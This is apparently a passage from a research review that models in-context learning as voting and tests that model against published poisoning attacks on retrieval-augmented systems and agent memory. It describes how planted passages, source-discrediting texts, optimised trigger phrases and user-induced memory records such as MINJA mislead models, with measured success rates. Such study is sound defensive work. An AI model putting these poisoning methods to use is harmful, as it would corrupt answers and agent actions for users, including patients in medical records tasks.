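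That conclusion is too general. He and colleagues put the loss from random labels at under 7%, but their own results include a fall from 73.1% to 43.6% for Llama 2 on a task with four emotions. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports that random labels on a task with four animals lowered accuracy from 78% to 73% in Llama 3.2 1B but from 78% to 46% in Pythia 1B.

Consistently wrong labels do much more harm. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reversed every label in the examples. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.4% with no examples to 47.4% with eight reversed ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn reversed labels, partly because no prediction matched both the true label and the reversed one, but no prediction could, since the two always differ. A better measure is the share of predictions that followed the reversed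 labels, which was 52.6%. A vote would have followed them almost every time, and a model that ignored labels would have kept its accuracy near 90%.

### Counting prior knowledge as votes

Defenders of the voting model can reply that training has already given the model a preference, and that this preference acts like extra votes. Let p₀(y) be the model's probability for answer y without any examples, and let w be the weight of that prior, measured in votes. The score of an answer is then

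score(y) = w·p₀(y) + Σ K(q, x_i), summed over the examples with label y

If all examples count equally, an attacker who adds m votes for b to a prompt where a leads must satisfy

m > s_a − s_b + w(p₀(a) − p₀(b))

The last term is the prior margin, which is how much the model's training favours the true answer over the false one. It is negative if the model already prefers the false answer.

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) provides some theoretical support for this reply. In its analysis, a trained linear attention layer performs ridge regression, and the penalty λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the tasks seen in training. If n examples all lie at the query's position, with length 1, the ridge formula reduces to Σy_i/(n + λ). This is the average after adding λ examples labelled 0, the typical answer in that setting, so the prior has the same weight as λ examples.

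The reported results allow a rough estimate of the prior margin in real models. Suppose each of five random labels votes for or against the correct labelling. A prior margin of two votes gives the right answer unless at least four labels are wrong, so it preserves 26 out of 32 correct answers, or 81%. A margin of four votes fails only when all five labels are wrong, so it preserves 97%. Llama 2 kept 93% of its clean accuracy, and GPT-4 kept 97%. Similar arithmetic gives the other estimates below.

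| Model and task | Result | Prior margin implied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 93% of accuracy kept with 5 random labels | 2 to 4 votes |
| GPT-4, film reviews | 97% of accuracy kept with 5 random labels | About 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, dogs and cats | 42% correct with 7 of 8 labels against the answer, 0% with all 8 | Just under 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 47% correct with 8 reversed labels | About 8 |
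| GPT-2, Nadal's sport | Answer changed after 2, 8 and 11 copies | Up to 2, 8 and 11 |

The Qwen3-8B result, from Liu, is the most informative because one margin must fit two measurements. With seven labels for "cat" and one for "dog", a margin just under six leaves "dog" slightly behind, which fits the measured 42%. With eight for "cat", the same margin leaves "dog" more than two votes behind, which fits the measured 0%. A pure vote predicts close to 0% in both cases.

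### Evidence that adds up more slowly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a related formula to how models change their behaviour as examples accumulate:

log odds of the new behaviour = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds of the behaviour before any examples, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α measures how quickly the effect of additional examples diminishes. The behaviour becomes more likely than not once N exceeds N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.5, doubling b quadruples the number of examples needed.

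In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received up to 128 answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, while its internal activity was also adjusted. The formula's predictions correlated with held-out results at 0.98. All the examples in each prompt supported the same behaviour, so the experiment tests how the formula weighs evidence against a prior, but not how it handles prompts that mix honest and planted examples.

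Krishna Kumar's results show the same diminishing effect. Eight reversed labels lowered the log odds of a correct answer on film reviews from 2.24 to −0.10. If all eight had contributed equally, the first would have lowered accuracy by about 3 points, but on sentiment tasks the first lowered it by 5 to 10 points. The first reversed label therefore has a larger effect than the average one, and an exponent 1 − α between about 0.5 and 0.8 would fit.

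Bigelow and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B can adopt changed sentiment labels, but only after many more examples than it needs to adopt a persona. The inability Krishna Kumar inferred may just be a threshold above eight examples.

Model size has no consistent effect. Larger GPT-2 models needed more copies of the basketball sentence, and Zhang and colleagues prove that wider attention heads tolerate a larger shift between training tasks and test tasks. But Llama 3.1 70B adopted personas after a few examples, faster than the smaller models. Both outcomes are consistent with the formula because N* depends on the ratio of b to γ, and a larger model may have a stronger prior and also get more evidence from each example. The recent tests mostly use open models with at most 12 billion parameters, so they give little evidence of how these two effects balance in the strongest current models.

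### Where extra votes do not help

The formula's clearest failure is that it ignores the order of the examples. Liu took a prompt whose labels all opposed the correct answer and added one example with the right label. The added example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first. Both prompts have the same vote count and prior, so the formula also needs a weight for recency.

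A prior also can't be a fixed number of votes for a particular word. When Liu labelled eight examples with five nonsense words, models gave "dog" a probability of less than 0.2%, although no nonsense word appeared more than twice. If the prior were worth six votes for "dog", "dog" would have won easily. In a related test without examples, the models usually ranked "dog" above the other animals but still gave it a probability of at most 0.2%. The prior seems to shift probability among answers that the prompt has already made available.

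The formula gets even the direction of the change in accuracy wrong on one of Krishna Kumar's tasks, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B was right 40.6% of the time without examples. With a prior that weak, the formula predicts that eight examples with reversed labels will lower accuracy further, but accuracy rose to 71.6%. The examples must have taught the model something that reversing their labels did not remove, perhaps how the task works.

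The effect of wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two equally accurate sets of labels in long prompts. Labels that a model had generated itself worked substantially better than labels with random errors, possibly because the model's own mistakes agreed with its prior.

For retrieval, the extended formula predicts that the number of planted passages an attacker needs depends on how well the model already knows the answer. A prior margin of six votes would protect a well-known fact even if all five passages in a prompt were poisoned. A patient's prescription or a colleague's new address has no such protection, because the model could not have learned it in training. Developers can estimate the prior by asking the model the question without passages, but they can't add this estimate to a certificate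 because it is not a bound.

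## Poisoned passages in a document store: predicted and measured effects

Researchers who write corrupted examples into a prompt control how many the model sees, but an attacker who plants passages in a document store needs the retriever to select them. If each retrieved passage counts as one vote for an answer, the size of the store should not matter once the planted passages are the ones nearest to the question, and the attack should start to work when they outnumber the passages that support the true answer. Experiments confirm the prediction about store size. The prediction about numbers holds only approximately, and it fails badly when an attacker words a single passage to discredit the others.

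### Being retrieved and being persuasive

Zou and colleagues built PoisonedRAG around the two conditions described earlier, that a planted text must be retrieved and must then lead the model to the false answer. They want each text to produce that answer even when the model reads no other passage, so each counts as one vote for the false answer under the working definition of a passage's label.

When the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, each planted text is the target question followed by about 30 words of invented evidence, which GPT-4 writes. The question brings the text close to the query, and the evidence supplies the false answer. Zou and colleagues compared this with attacks that meet only one of the conditions, or meet one of them poorly. They used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. The attacker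 plants five texts per question and the retriever returns five, so the retrieval score is the share of returned texts that are planted.

| What the attacker plants | Retrieval score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone (Naive Attack) | 1.00 | 3% |
| Meaningless text optimised for the retriever | 0.99 | 1% |
| Meaningless text optimised for the language model | 0.00 | 2% |
| False evidence without the question | 0.48 | 69% |
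| An order to give the false answer, including the question | 0.73 | 62% |
| PoisonedRAG: the question plus false evidence | 0.96 | 97% |

Passages that copy the question fill every passage slot in the prompt but have almost no effect on the answer. This fits the voting model, in which a passage that supports no answer adds no vote, no matter how close it is to the question.

Orders filled almost three quarters of the retrieved places but succeeded less often than false evidence, which filled about half and succeeded 69% of the time. PaLM 2 seems to have treated these texts more as evidence than as commands.

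### Five texts among millions

The NQ store holds about 2.7 million texts, so the five planted for a question make up roughly one text in 540,000. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack with the same questions on a full copy of English Wikipedia, cut into 21 million texts. Success was 95%, only two percentage points lower than on the NQ store, although the Wikipedia store was about eight times as large. Local contamination was about 95% in both stores, while the poisoned share of the whole store was not a useful predictor of success in either.

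Planted texts reached the prompt for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and changed none of the answers. The attack still usually worked when GPT-4 rephrased the target questions, though the planted texts' share of the prompt fell from 96% to 83% and the success rate fell from 97% to 87%.

These success rates are slightly too high, because a reply counts as a success if it contains the false answer anywhere. In one counted reply, GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. When the researchers judged GPT-4's replies by eye, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

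The headline result can't test the predicted threshold. With five planted texts and k = 5, an average of 4.8 of the five passages in each prompt were poisoned, so a majority vote, a kernel average, and a model that copied one passage at random would all fail.

Attack success changed in the predicted direction when either the number of planted texts or the number of retrieved passages, k, was varied alone. With k fixed at five, success rose as the attacker planted up to five texts, then levelled off because five texts already filled every retrieved place. With five planted texts, success was high up to k = 5 and fell at larger k, as unpoisoned passages were retrieved too.

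At k = 50, when only five of the 50 retrieved passages were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions combine facts from different articles. This may not be a failure of majority voting, because few Wikipedia passages state the answer to such a question. The five planted passages could easily be a majority of those that state any answer, even with 45 others in the prompt.

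### How many of the five must be poisoned

Zou and colleagues also set how many of the five texts in the prompt were planted, which comes closest to a direct test of the threshold. The last column of the table gives the equal-voting prediction for an invented mix of questions.

| Poisoned passages out of five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Equal votes, invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% | 48% |
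| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% | 76% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

(MS-MARCO is a set of questions with passages from the web.)

If all five passages normally supported the true answer, attack success would be 0% with two poisoned passages and 100% with three. The measured curves have no such jump. However, unpoisoned passages often don't support any answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five passages for 50 NQ questions without any attack. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four.

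To show how much such thin margins could explain, the invented mix assumes that 30% of questions have no passage supporting the true answer, the share that PaLM 2 got wrong on NQ without an attack. Another 36% have one supporting passage, 20% have two and 14% have three. These three shares are guesses, chosen to make the first two rows match NQ. The attacker is assumed to win half of all ties. One poisoned passage then wins outright on 30% of questions and ties on 36%, so the attack succeeds on 48%. Two poisoned passages win outright on 66% and tie on 20%, so the attack succeeds on 76%.

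A mixture of sharp thresholds can therefore look like a smooth curve at the start, but no mixture can produce the rest of the curve. With three poisoned passages, at most two honest ones remain, so under equal voting the attacker wins every question. But the attack failed against PaLM 2 on 16% of NQ questions with three poisoned passages and on 10% with four.

A preference from training for the true answer would explain the resistance, but it can't work quite like a block of extra votes, because the resistance vanished when all five passages were poisoned. As in the earlier tests with nonsense labels, the preference seems to help only answers already in the prompt, so one accurate passage can sometimes outweigh four false ones. PaLM 2's instructions may have encouraged it to rely on answers in the passages, since they told it to say it didn't know if it could not find the answer there.

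### Altering one, two or three passages

Fasolino's dose study, from September 2026, edits passages after retrieval. It uses a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, with k set to 3. The passages come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, plus ten that Fasolino wrote. Each edit swaps a name, changes a number or inserts a negation. The fooled rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly from clean passages but not after the edits.

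| Passages altered | Fooled | Repeated the false value | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The model often declined to answer rather than repeat the false passage, so the word "fooled" can mislead. With all three passages altered, it abstained in 62.9% of runs and repeated the false value in 15.2%. These outcomes overlap, because in more than half of the answers that repeated a false value, the model then called the context insufficient. The attack was much better at stopping the system from answering than at producing a particular wrong answer. A majority vote cannot abstain, because it always returns a label.

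Thin margins again explain part of the curve. If all three passages supported the true answer, one alteration should have no effect and two should be enough to change the answer. If only one passage supports it and the edits land on passages at random, the chance of altering that passage is 33%, 67% and 100% for one, two and three alterations. The measured 35.7% for one alteration is close to this prediction. The other two figures are lower than predicted, perhaps because some edits changed a detail that the question didn't ask about. Fasolino added the ten passages because FEVER's own sentences were often too terse to support an answer, so many questions probably relied on a single source.

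The table can't establish a dose-response curve, though, because Fasolino did not randomly assign the number of altered passages. The program requested a number of passages to alter, but an edit took effect only where a passage contained something to edit. When it requested three, edits that changed numbers succeeded in all three passages only 6% of the time, and negations 37%. Each row therefore contains a different mix of questions and edits. For example, the runs in the first row used clean passages, yet the model abstained in 31.3% of them, compared with 12.2% when it answered the full set of questions from clean passages.

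The mix may also explain why the model repeats the false value less often in the last row. About half the runs in that row used negations, which the model almost never repeated at any dose. In the runs with number changes, it repeated the false number every time, although there were only about nine such runs. Fasolino suggests instead that refusals replace false answers once every passage is corrupt.

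Two control conditions show that the model's own knowledge did little to protect it. With no passages and permission to use what it knew, Llama answered 83.7% of questions correctly, compared with 77.6% with clean passages. With three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from them, it abstained in all 147 runs. If knowledge from training simply added votes to the count, those votes would have decided the answer, because the irrelevant passages supported none. The instruction seems to have reduced the weight of those votes to zero, so a developer who tells a model to rely strictly on its sources may be removing a defence.

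### One passage against the rest

Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker to one text per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, also starts with the question, but then describes the true answer as out of date and the false one as confirmed by newer information. A plain version joins fixed sentences together, and a second version has a language model rewrite them as natural prose. On NQ with k = 5, the plain version did far better than a single PoisonedRAG text:

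| Model | One PoisonedRAG text | One order | One CorruptRAG text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 67% | 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 78% | 94% |

Both kinds of false evidence reached the prompt at least 98% of the time, so the models were exposed to them about equally. If each passage had an equal vote, both kinds would succeed equally often, but their measured success rates differ by 28 to 37 points. For these four models, what a planted passage contains matters about as much as whether honest passages outnumber it.

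The gap between the attacks widened when Zhang and colleagues added passages that state the correct answer to the context. The success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text against GPT-4o mini fell from 69% to 14%, roughly as the voting model predicts, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. The voting model therefore works fairly well for a passage that only asserts something false, but fails for one that comments on the other passages.

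There are two possible explanations. The CorruptRAG text could have enough weight to outvote the other passages, as a passage with a very high attention score would, or it could cancel the honest passages' votes by leading the model to treat those passages as obsolete. The wording of the text makes some cancelling likely, but Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two explanations, and the published numbers fit either. The test proposed earlier, which checks whether a planted text changes the odds between two honest answers, could distinguish them.

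Orders also worked better against these models than against PaLM 2. A single order beat a single PoisonedRAG text on all four, even though it reached the prompt less often (90% of the time). Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question and Zhang and colleagues planted one, so the comparison between the studies isn't exact. Still, it suggests that a model that treats passages as evidence in one study may not do so in the next.

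### Copies of the same record

If a model counts every passage separately, an attacker should gain by repeating one. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested this on debatable claims and on web questions with conflicting evidence. Their prompts started with two records on one side and one on the other. The researchers then included the lone record four times, which gave its side a 4–2 majority.

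A majority vote would switch every answer to the repeated side. Across six open models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters, the share of answers favouring that side rose by 9 to 52 percentage points. Phi-4-mini shifted least and the two 14-billion-parameter models were among those that shifted most, so the larger models were not safer in this test.

The copies worked nearly as well as real corroboration. In the four models for which Liu and colleagues report the full comparison, four copies of one record had between 70% and 96% of the effect of four different records. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fit a ridge regression to their context. In the earlier ridge example, with λ = 1, three extra copies add only a fifth as much to the score as three unrelated passages. The comparison is rough because scores and answers are different measures, but the gap is large.

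Repetition had much less effect on questions of fact. Liu and colleagues gave models two true records and between one and eight copies of a false one. If every record had an equal vote, the false answer would win at three copies. Going from one copy to eight lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in Qwen3-4B and 27.0 in Phi-4-mini. If each copy did count as a full vote, the Qwen models' priors must have favoured the true answer by at least six votes on almost every question.

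Yet four copies moved Qwen3-8B by 32 to 42 points on the debatable questions. Phi-4-mini showed the opposite pattern, moving little on debatable questions and a lot on factual ones. A model's vulnerability to repetition evidently depends on the type of question, so a developer cannot capture it in a single measurement.

How text is divided into records also affects the result. Liu and colleagues presented the same 160 words, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting them raised the probability of the answer the text supported by 10 to 33 points. Some of this increase came from the extra headings and labels. When both versions had the same layout, the increase shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and four of the 16 estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

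Some systems cut documents into overlapping chunks, so a planted sentence can appear more than once. With the default settings of OpenAI's service, a sentence in the middle of a long file appears in two chunks. If the retriever returns both, the planted sentence may get two votes.

Equal voting also ignores order, which reversed the direction of the effect in one experiment. Liu and colleagues wrote reports about fictional products so that the models had no prior knowledge of them. Splitting four independent reports into separate records raised Qwen3-8B's probability for the side they supported by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 points in the reverse order. The two effects average to a drop of about 4 points, which is much smaller than either.

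### Agents, rerankers and rival attackers

In the attacks described so far, the planted passages mostly reached the prompt. Other retrieval methods can keep them out, which lowers the attack success rate but is not evidence of how the model weighs the passages in its prompt.

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching until it has an answer. The attack success rate was 72% on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for the ordinary system. The agent writes its own search queries, so a planted text that opens with the user's question may no longer be the nearest to the query. Searching several times also retrieves more unpoisoned passages. Either change would lower local contamination, but the paper doesn't report how many planted texts the agent read, so it is unclear whether the agent also weighed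 those texts differently.

A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and passes the best few on to the language model. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained two rerankers on data with no examples of attacks. They also added the target question to every candidate, so that planted texts gained no advantage from containing it. The table gives attack success against Llama 3 8B on NQ.

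| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, natural prose | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| CorruptRAG, plain | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| Order to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |

The plain CorruptRAG text influences the language model most, but a reranker removes nearly all of that influence. The text is mostly about which sources to trust, while a reranker favours passages about the subject of the question. False evidence without the question most closely resembles an ordinary passage and loses the least influence. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off between ranking well and strongly influencing the model once the passage is in the prompt.

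This limit can be overcome. Yang and colleagues then wrote poisoned passages in the direct, authoritative style that rerankers favour, and altered about 1% of the characters to raise the passages' scores further. They report strong attack success even with a single poisoned document.

Attackers can also interfere with one another. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests two or more attackers promoting different false answers to the same question. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 74% when it attacked alone to an average of 8% in these contests, and its retrieval score fell from 0.97 to 0.10. Both fell by a factor of between nine and ten, so PoisonedRAG probably lost most of the contests during retrieval, before the language model read any passages.

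This is how a top-k rule should behave. It also means that an attack's success when used alone is a poor guide to its success against rival attacks. The AdvDecoding method succeeded only 49% of the time alone but consistently beat PoisonedRAG in direct competition. GASLITE, the strongest method in both settings, still won 58% of the time on average when competing. When several attackers target the same question, such as which of two products to buy, results from lone attackers probably overstate what most of these methods would achieve.

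### Five models and one false passage

Most of these attacks used models that are now old. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five systems, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It used 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. For each question, the store holds one correct document and twelve corrupted versions, and a filter controls which versions the retriever can return. The retriever uses k = 5.

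When the filter allows only documents with a false answer of one type and severity, the store holds just one document about each question. The other four passages in the prompt should then concern other questions and contribute no votes, so these runs are a fairly clean test of one false vote against a model's own knowledge. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | No passages | One false passage | One passage with both answers | All versions mixed |
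|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 89% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 52% | 51% | 82% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 50% | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 30% | 42% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 27% | 32% | 75% |

A pure vote would put the second column at 0% for every model. Qwen3-32B and Llama come closest to that result. The false passage has little effect on Opus, although Opus readily uses correct passages and reaches 99.7% when the store is clean.

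The earlier formula for prior knowledge multiplies a model's confidence by a weight, w, which differs greatly between Qwen3-32B and Opus. Qwen answers more of these questions unaided than Opus does, but a single false passage lowers its score by 53 points, compared with 4 for Opus. Asking a model the question without passages may reveal its initial answer, but not how likely it is to keep that answer when a passage contradicts it.

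The documents containing both answers start with the correct one and then add a claim that another is right. If a model gives the two answers equal weight, its own knowledge should decide between them, and accuracy should be at least as high as with no passages. Only Opus behaves this way. The other four models do much worse than they would with no passages, so they give the contradiction more weight than the original statement, perhaps because it comes last or because it reads like a correction. Sonnet's accuracy also varied with the contradiction's tone, from 41% when it was moderately assertive to about 56% when it was either hedged or blunt, though a language model assigned those grades and nobody checked them against human judgement.

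In the mixed store, about 79% of the passages that the retriever returned were corrupted, but most answers survived in all five models. Equal voting predicts this result because two of the four types of corruption leave the correct answer in place. They only introduce an error in a figure or add irrelevant sentences. If the retriever returned all four types equally often, an average prompt would have about three passages supporting the correct answer, one supporting a false answer and one supporting both.

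Yang and colleagues did not vary the number of false passages in the top five, so the newest models' thresholds have still not been measured. MMLU also gives these models an advantage they would not have with a private document store, because its questions have been public for years and probably appear in their training data.

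## Poisoned memory: when agents retrieve their own past

Agents that retrieve their own past tasks as worked examples most closely match a nearest-neighbour method. The old request is the position x_i, and the reasoning or actions that followed it are the label y_i. Each record is therefore stored with its label, whereas a document has no label until someone asks a question.

This separation of position and label helps an attacker. A passage planted in a document store must both resemble the question and contain the false answer, and these aims conflict. When an agent retrieves records by comparing only requests, the attacker can plant a record that copies a likely request exactly and pairs it with any action.

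### Moving the query to an empty region

AgentPoison, an attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), assumes an attacker who can write to the store directly and can also get a short trigger phrase into a later request. The researchers search for a phrase that would move the embeddings of all requests containing it close together and far from the clusters of ordinary requests. The planted records also contain the phrase, so a request with the trigger lands among them, while other requests land elsewhere and the agent handles them normally.

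The bounds on concentrated attacks imply that false labels do the most damage where honest examples are scarce. The query is fixed in that theory, but AgentPoison creates a sparse region and moves the query into it, so a few planted records can fill the neighbourhood however large the store is. When Chen and colleagues stopped rewarding distance from ordinary requests, retrieval success for a question-answering agent fell from 66% to 26%.

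They tested three agents, each with two language models and two types of retriever. The table averages the four combinations.

| Agent | Planted records | Retrieval success | Target action after retrieval | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 in about 23,000 | 81% | 80% | 58% |
| Question answering | 4 in about 10,000 | 64% | 43% | 69% |
| Medical records | 2 in about 700 | 98% | 55% | 62% |

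The overall average success rates are 81% for retrieval, 59% for action and 63% end to end. Only the retrieval figure matches the abstract, which reports an average attack success rate above 80%. The abstract also says that less than 0.1% of the store was poisoned, but the figure for the medical store was about 0.3%.

The action rates are lower than a voting model predicts. The paper counts retrieval as successful only if every retrieved example is poisoned, and a vote among only poisoned examples should almost always produce the target action. With Llama 3, the medical agent produced it in only 22% of such cases with one retriever and 8% with the other. Some of these prompts may have contained honest examples, however. The paper also reports 62% retrieval success with a single planted record, which fits its definition only if the agent retrieves one example at a time.

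The end-to-end column probably includes many mistakes that the attacks didn't cause. In one test of the question-answering agent, a weaker attack called BadChain succeeded at retrieval 1% of the time and never produced the target action, yet its end-to-end rate was 45%. Without an attack, that agent answered only 51% of questions correctly. *MEMSAD* (2026) measured a lower action rate for AgentPoison with GPT-4o-mini, 20% when the model replied in plain text and 48% when it could use tools.

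### Getting the agent to write the record

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, lets an ordinary user poison a shared memory without a trigger. The user sends normal requests about the victim, such as a particular patient, and adds a false reason for using a different patient's data. The agent accepts the reason and saves the request with its own mistaken reasoning. The attacker then sends further requests with less and less of the added text. The agent still repeats the mistake because it retrieves its earlier records as examples. The memory ends up with ordinary requests paired with wrong reasoning, which the agent can retrieve when the victim next asks a question.

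The agents produced the intended reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests, and the saved records later misdirected 76.8% of the victims' requests. That second rate ranged from 57% for patient records to 99% for a shopping agent using GPT-4o. These memory stores were far more contaminated than AgentPoison's. In the medical tests, the memory was built from 15 attack requests, 50 honest ones and four starting examples, so up to 22% of its records were poisoned.

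Torres and colleagues tested their email attack, GhostWriter, on five memory systems and four language models, using 16 scenarios with emails and calendar invitations. The systems stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed a later action about 60% of the time.

ExpeL, the system closest to the voting model and the only one tested that stores past action sequences as examples, was the least affected by false evidence, at 28% to 63% depending on the language model. Torres and colleagues suggest that its agent treats records as examples rather than authoritative facts. But ExpeL was the least resistant to a standard prompt injection, which it followed 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost never did. The injected orders seem to have worked mainly when the agent first read them, since they rarely had any effect later through memory.

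### Share of the store and share of the prompt

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) compares the poisoned share of an agent's memory with the poisoned share of the records it retrieves. The attacker gives a data-analysis agent a documentation file containing code, which the agent runs. The code builds a memory of 100 harmless records and 10 that present unsafe shortcuts as validated practice. Over 12 test requests, 23 of the 48 retrieved records (47.9%) were poisoned, 5.3 times the poisoned share of the memory.

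The test was small, with about four retrieved records per request, and the researchers themselves wrote the harmless records, the planted ones and the test requests. They measured only retrieval, so the figure doesn't show whether the agent would have taken the shortcuts. Srivastava and He blame the combination of keyword search and embedding search, because a planted record needs to rank highly in only one of them. That is plausible, but they did not test either search alone.

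*Utility Under Attack* (2026) measured how poisoned memory affects answers. It added 360 false memories to a store, three for each of 120 questions. These made up 1.2% of the store but 20% of the retrieved context, about 17 times as much, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

The false memories filled only a fifth of the context, but most of the rest was probably irrelevant. If three false memories fill a fifth of the prompt, there are about twelve others, and perhaps only one or two of those contain the true answer. The false memories would then win a majority vote among the relevant records. A false memory also ranked first for every question, so a model that gives most weight to the nearest record would make the same mistakes.

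### When legitimate records help

In the voting model, legitimate records protect an answer only if they are close enough to the query to push planted records out of the top k or outvote them. Dong and colleagues tested this by varying the number of legitimate requests while keeping the number of attack requests fixed. The table gives attack success.

| Honest requests | Patient records (MIMIC-III) | Medication records (eICU) | Shopping |
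|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 96% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 88% | 98% |
| 75 | 44% | 82% | 97% |
| 100 | 31% | 89% | 98% |

If every attack request had worked, the poisoned share of both medical stores would have fallen from about 34% to 13%. But the attack's success rate fell by more than half on MIMIC-III and very little on the other store. Dong and colleagues point out that requests in MIMIC-III are short and similar across patients, so records about other patients can be retrieved instead of planted ones. Part of the decline came from the writing stage, where success fell from 100% to 82%.

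Correct records about the victim are more effective. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated a MINJA-style attack on a memory that started with six correct records.

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

Retrieving more records helped the attacker. Nearest-neighbour voting predicts this if the correct records are closest to the query and the planted ones are retrieved only as k grows. The Llama results are better evidence for this than the GPT-4o-mini results, because Llama wrote nearly all the bad records at every setting. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26% of them at k = 3 and all of them at k = 10. The paper argues that a hospital's millions of records would make the attack very difficult, but under the voting model this holds only if enough of those records are close to the victim's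 request.

A larger k can also hurt the attacker. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, planted five records and varied k. The weaker attacks succeeded most often at around k = 5, when planted records could fill every place, and less often at larger k, when retrieval also returned honest records. MemPoison, which uses an optimised trigger, succeeded every time at every k.

Legitimate records protect much less against attacks that use triggers, because they are far from the triggered requests in the embedding space. In *MEMSAD*'s store of 1,000 records, legitimate records diluted two attacks without triggers by factors of 4.6 and 7.1, while AgentPoison's retrieval rate stayed at 100%. In *MemPoison*, a single planted record ranked first more than 95% of the time as the number of legitimate records grew from 1,000 to 7,000. But when Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to a store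 of 2,000 records, its planted record ranked first for only 43% to 83% of triggered requests.

Yang and colleagues used their benchmark MemoryDojo to test whether a long history has the same effect. They gave agents about 48 sessions of harmless conversation before a series of tasks, one of which exposed the agent to poison. Two of the five memory systems, A-MEM and Memora, then retrieved the poison in 38% and 44% of later tasks, more than 30 percentage points below the rates without the history. Once retrieved, the poison led to the attacker's action about as often as before, a little over 10% of the time. In a third system, Letta, retrieval fell from 56% to 8% and the attack never affected a later task.

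Poison that affects few tasks can still affect many runs. With Memora, it affected only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task.

### Memory that edits what it stores

AgentPoison and MINJA assume that an agent saves its records intact. Many newer memory systems use a language model to pick out facts and rewrite them before saving them. Wang and colleagues tested three such systems with personal, medical and financial agents, each of which started with 2,000 honest entries. They normally planted one poisoned entry. The table gives the range of attack success across the three agents.

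| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

Editing can stop AgentPoison by dropping the trigger as irrelevant, saving it separately from the harmful content, or paraphrasing it so that it no longer matches later requests. Editing also removes parts of MINJA's reasoning, though testing MINJA with one planted entry also puts it at a disadvantage, because it is designed to plant many. MemPoison avoids these problems by using a trigger that resembles a proper name, which rewriting tends to preserve, and a sentence that makes the name and the harmful content depend on each other.

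Later summarising did not remove MemPoison's entry either. The attack still succeeded 92% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, during which the system repeatedly merged its memories. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% after ten rounds to 81% after 40, so merging damaged the legitimate memories more than the planted one.

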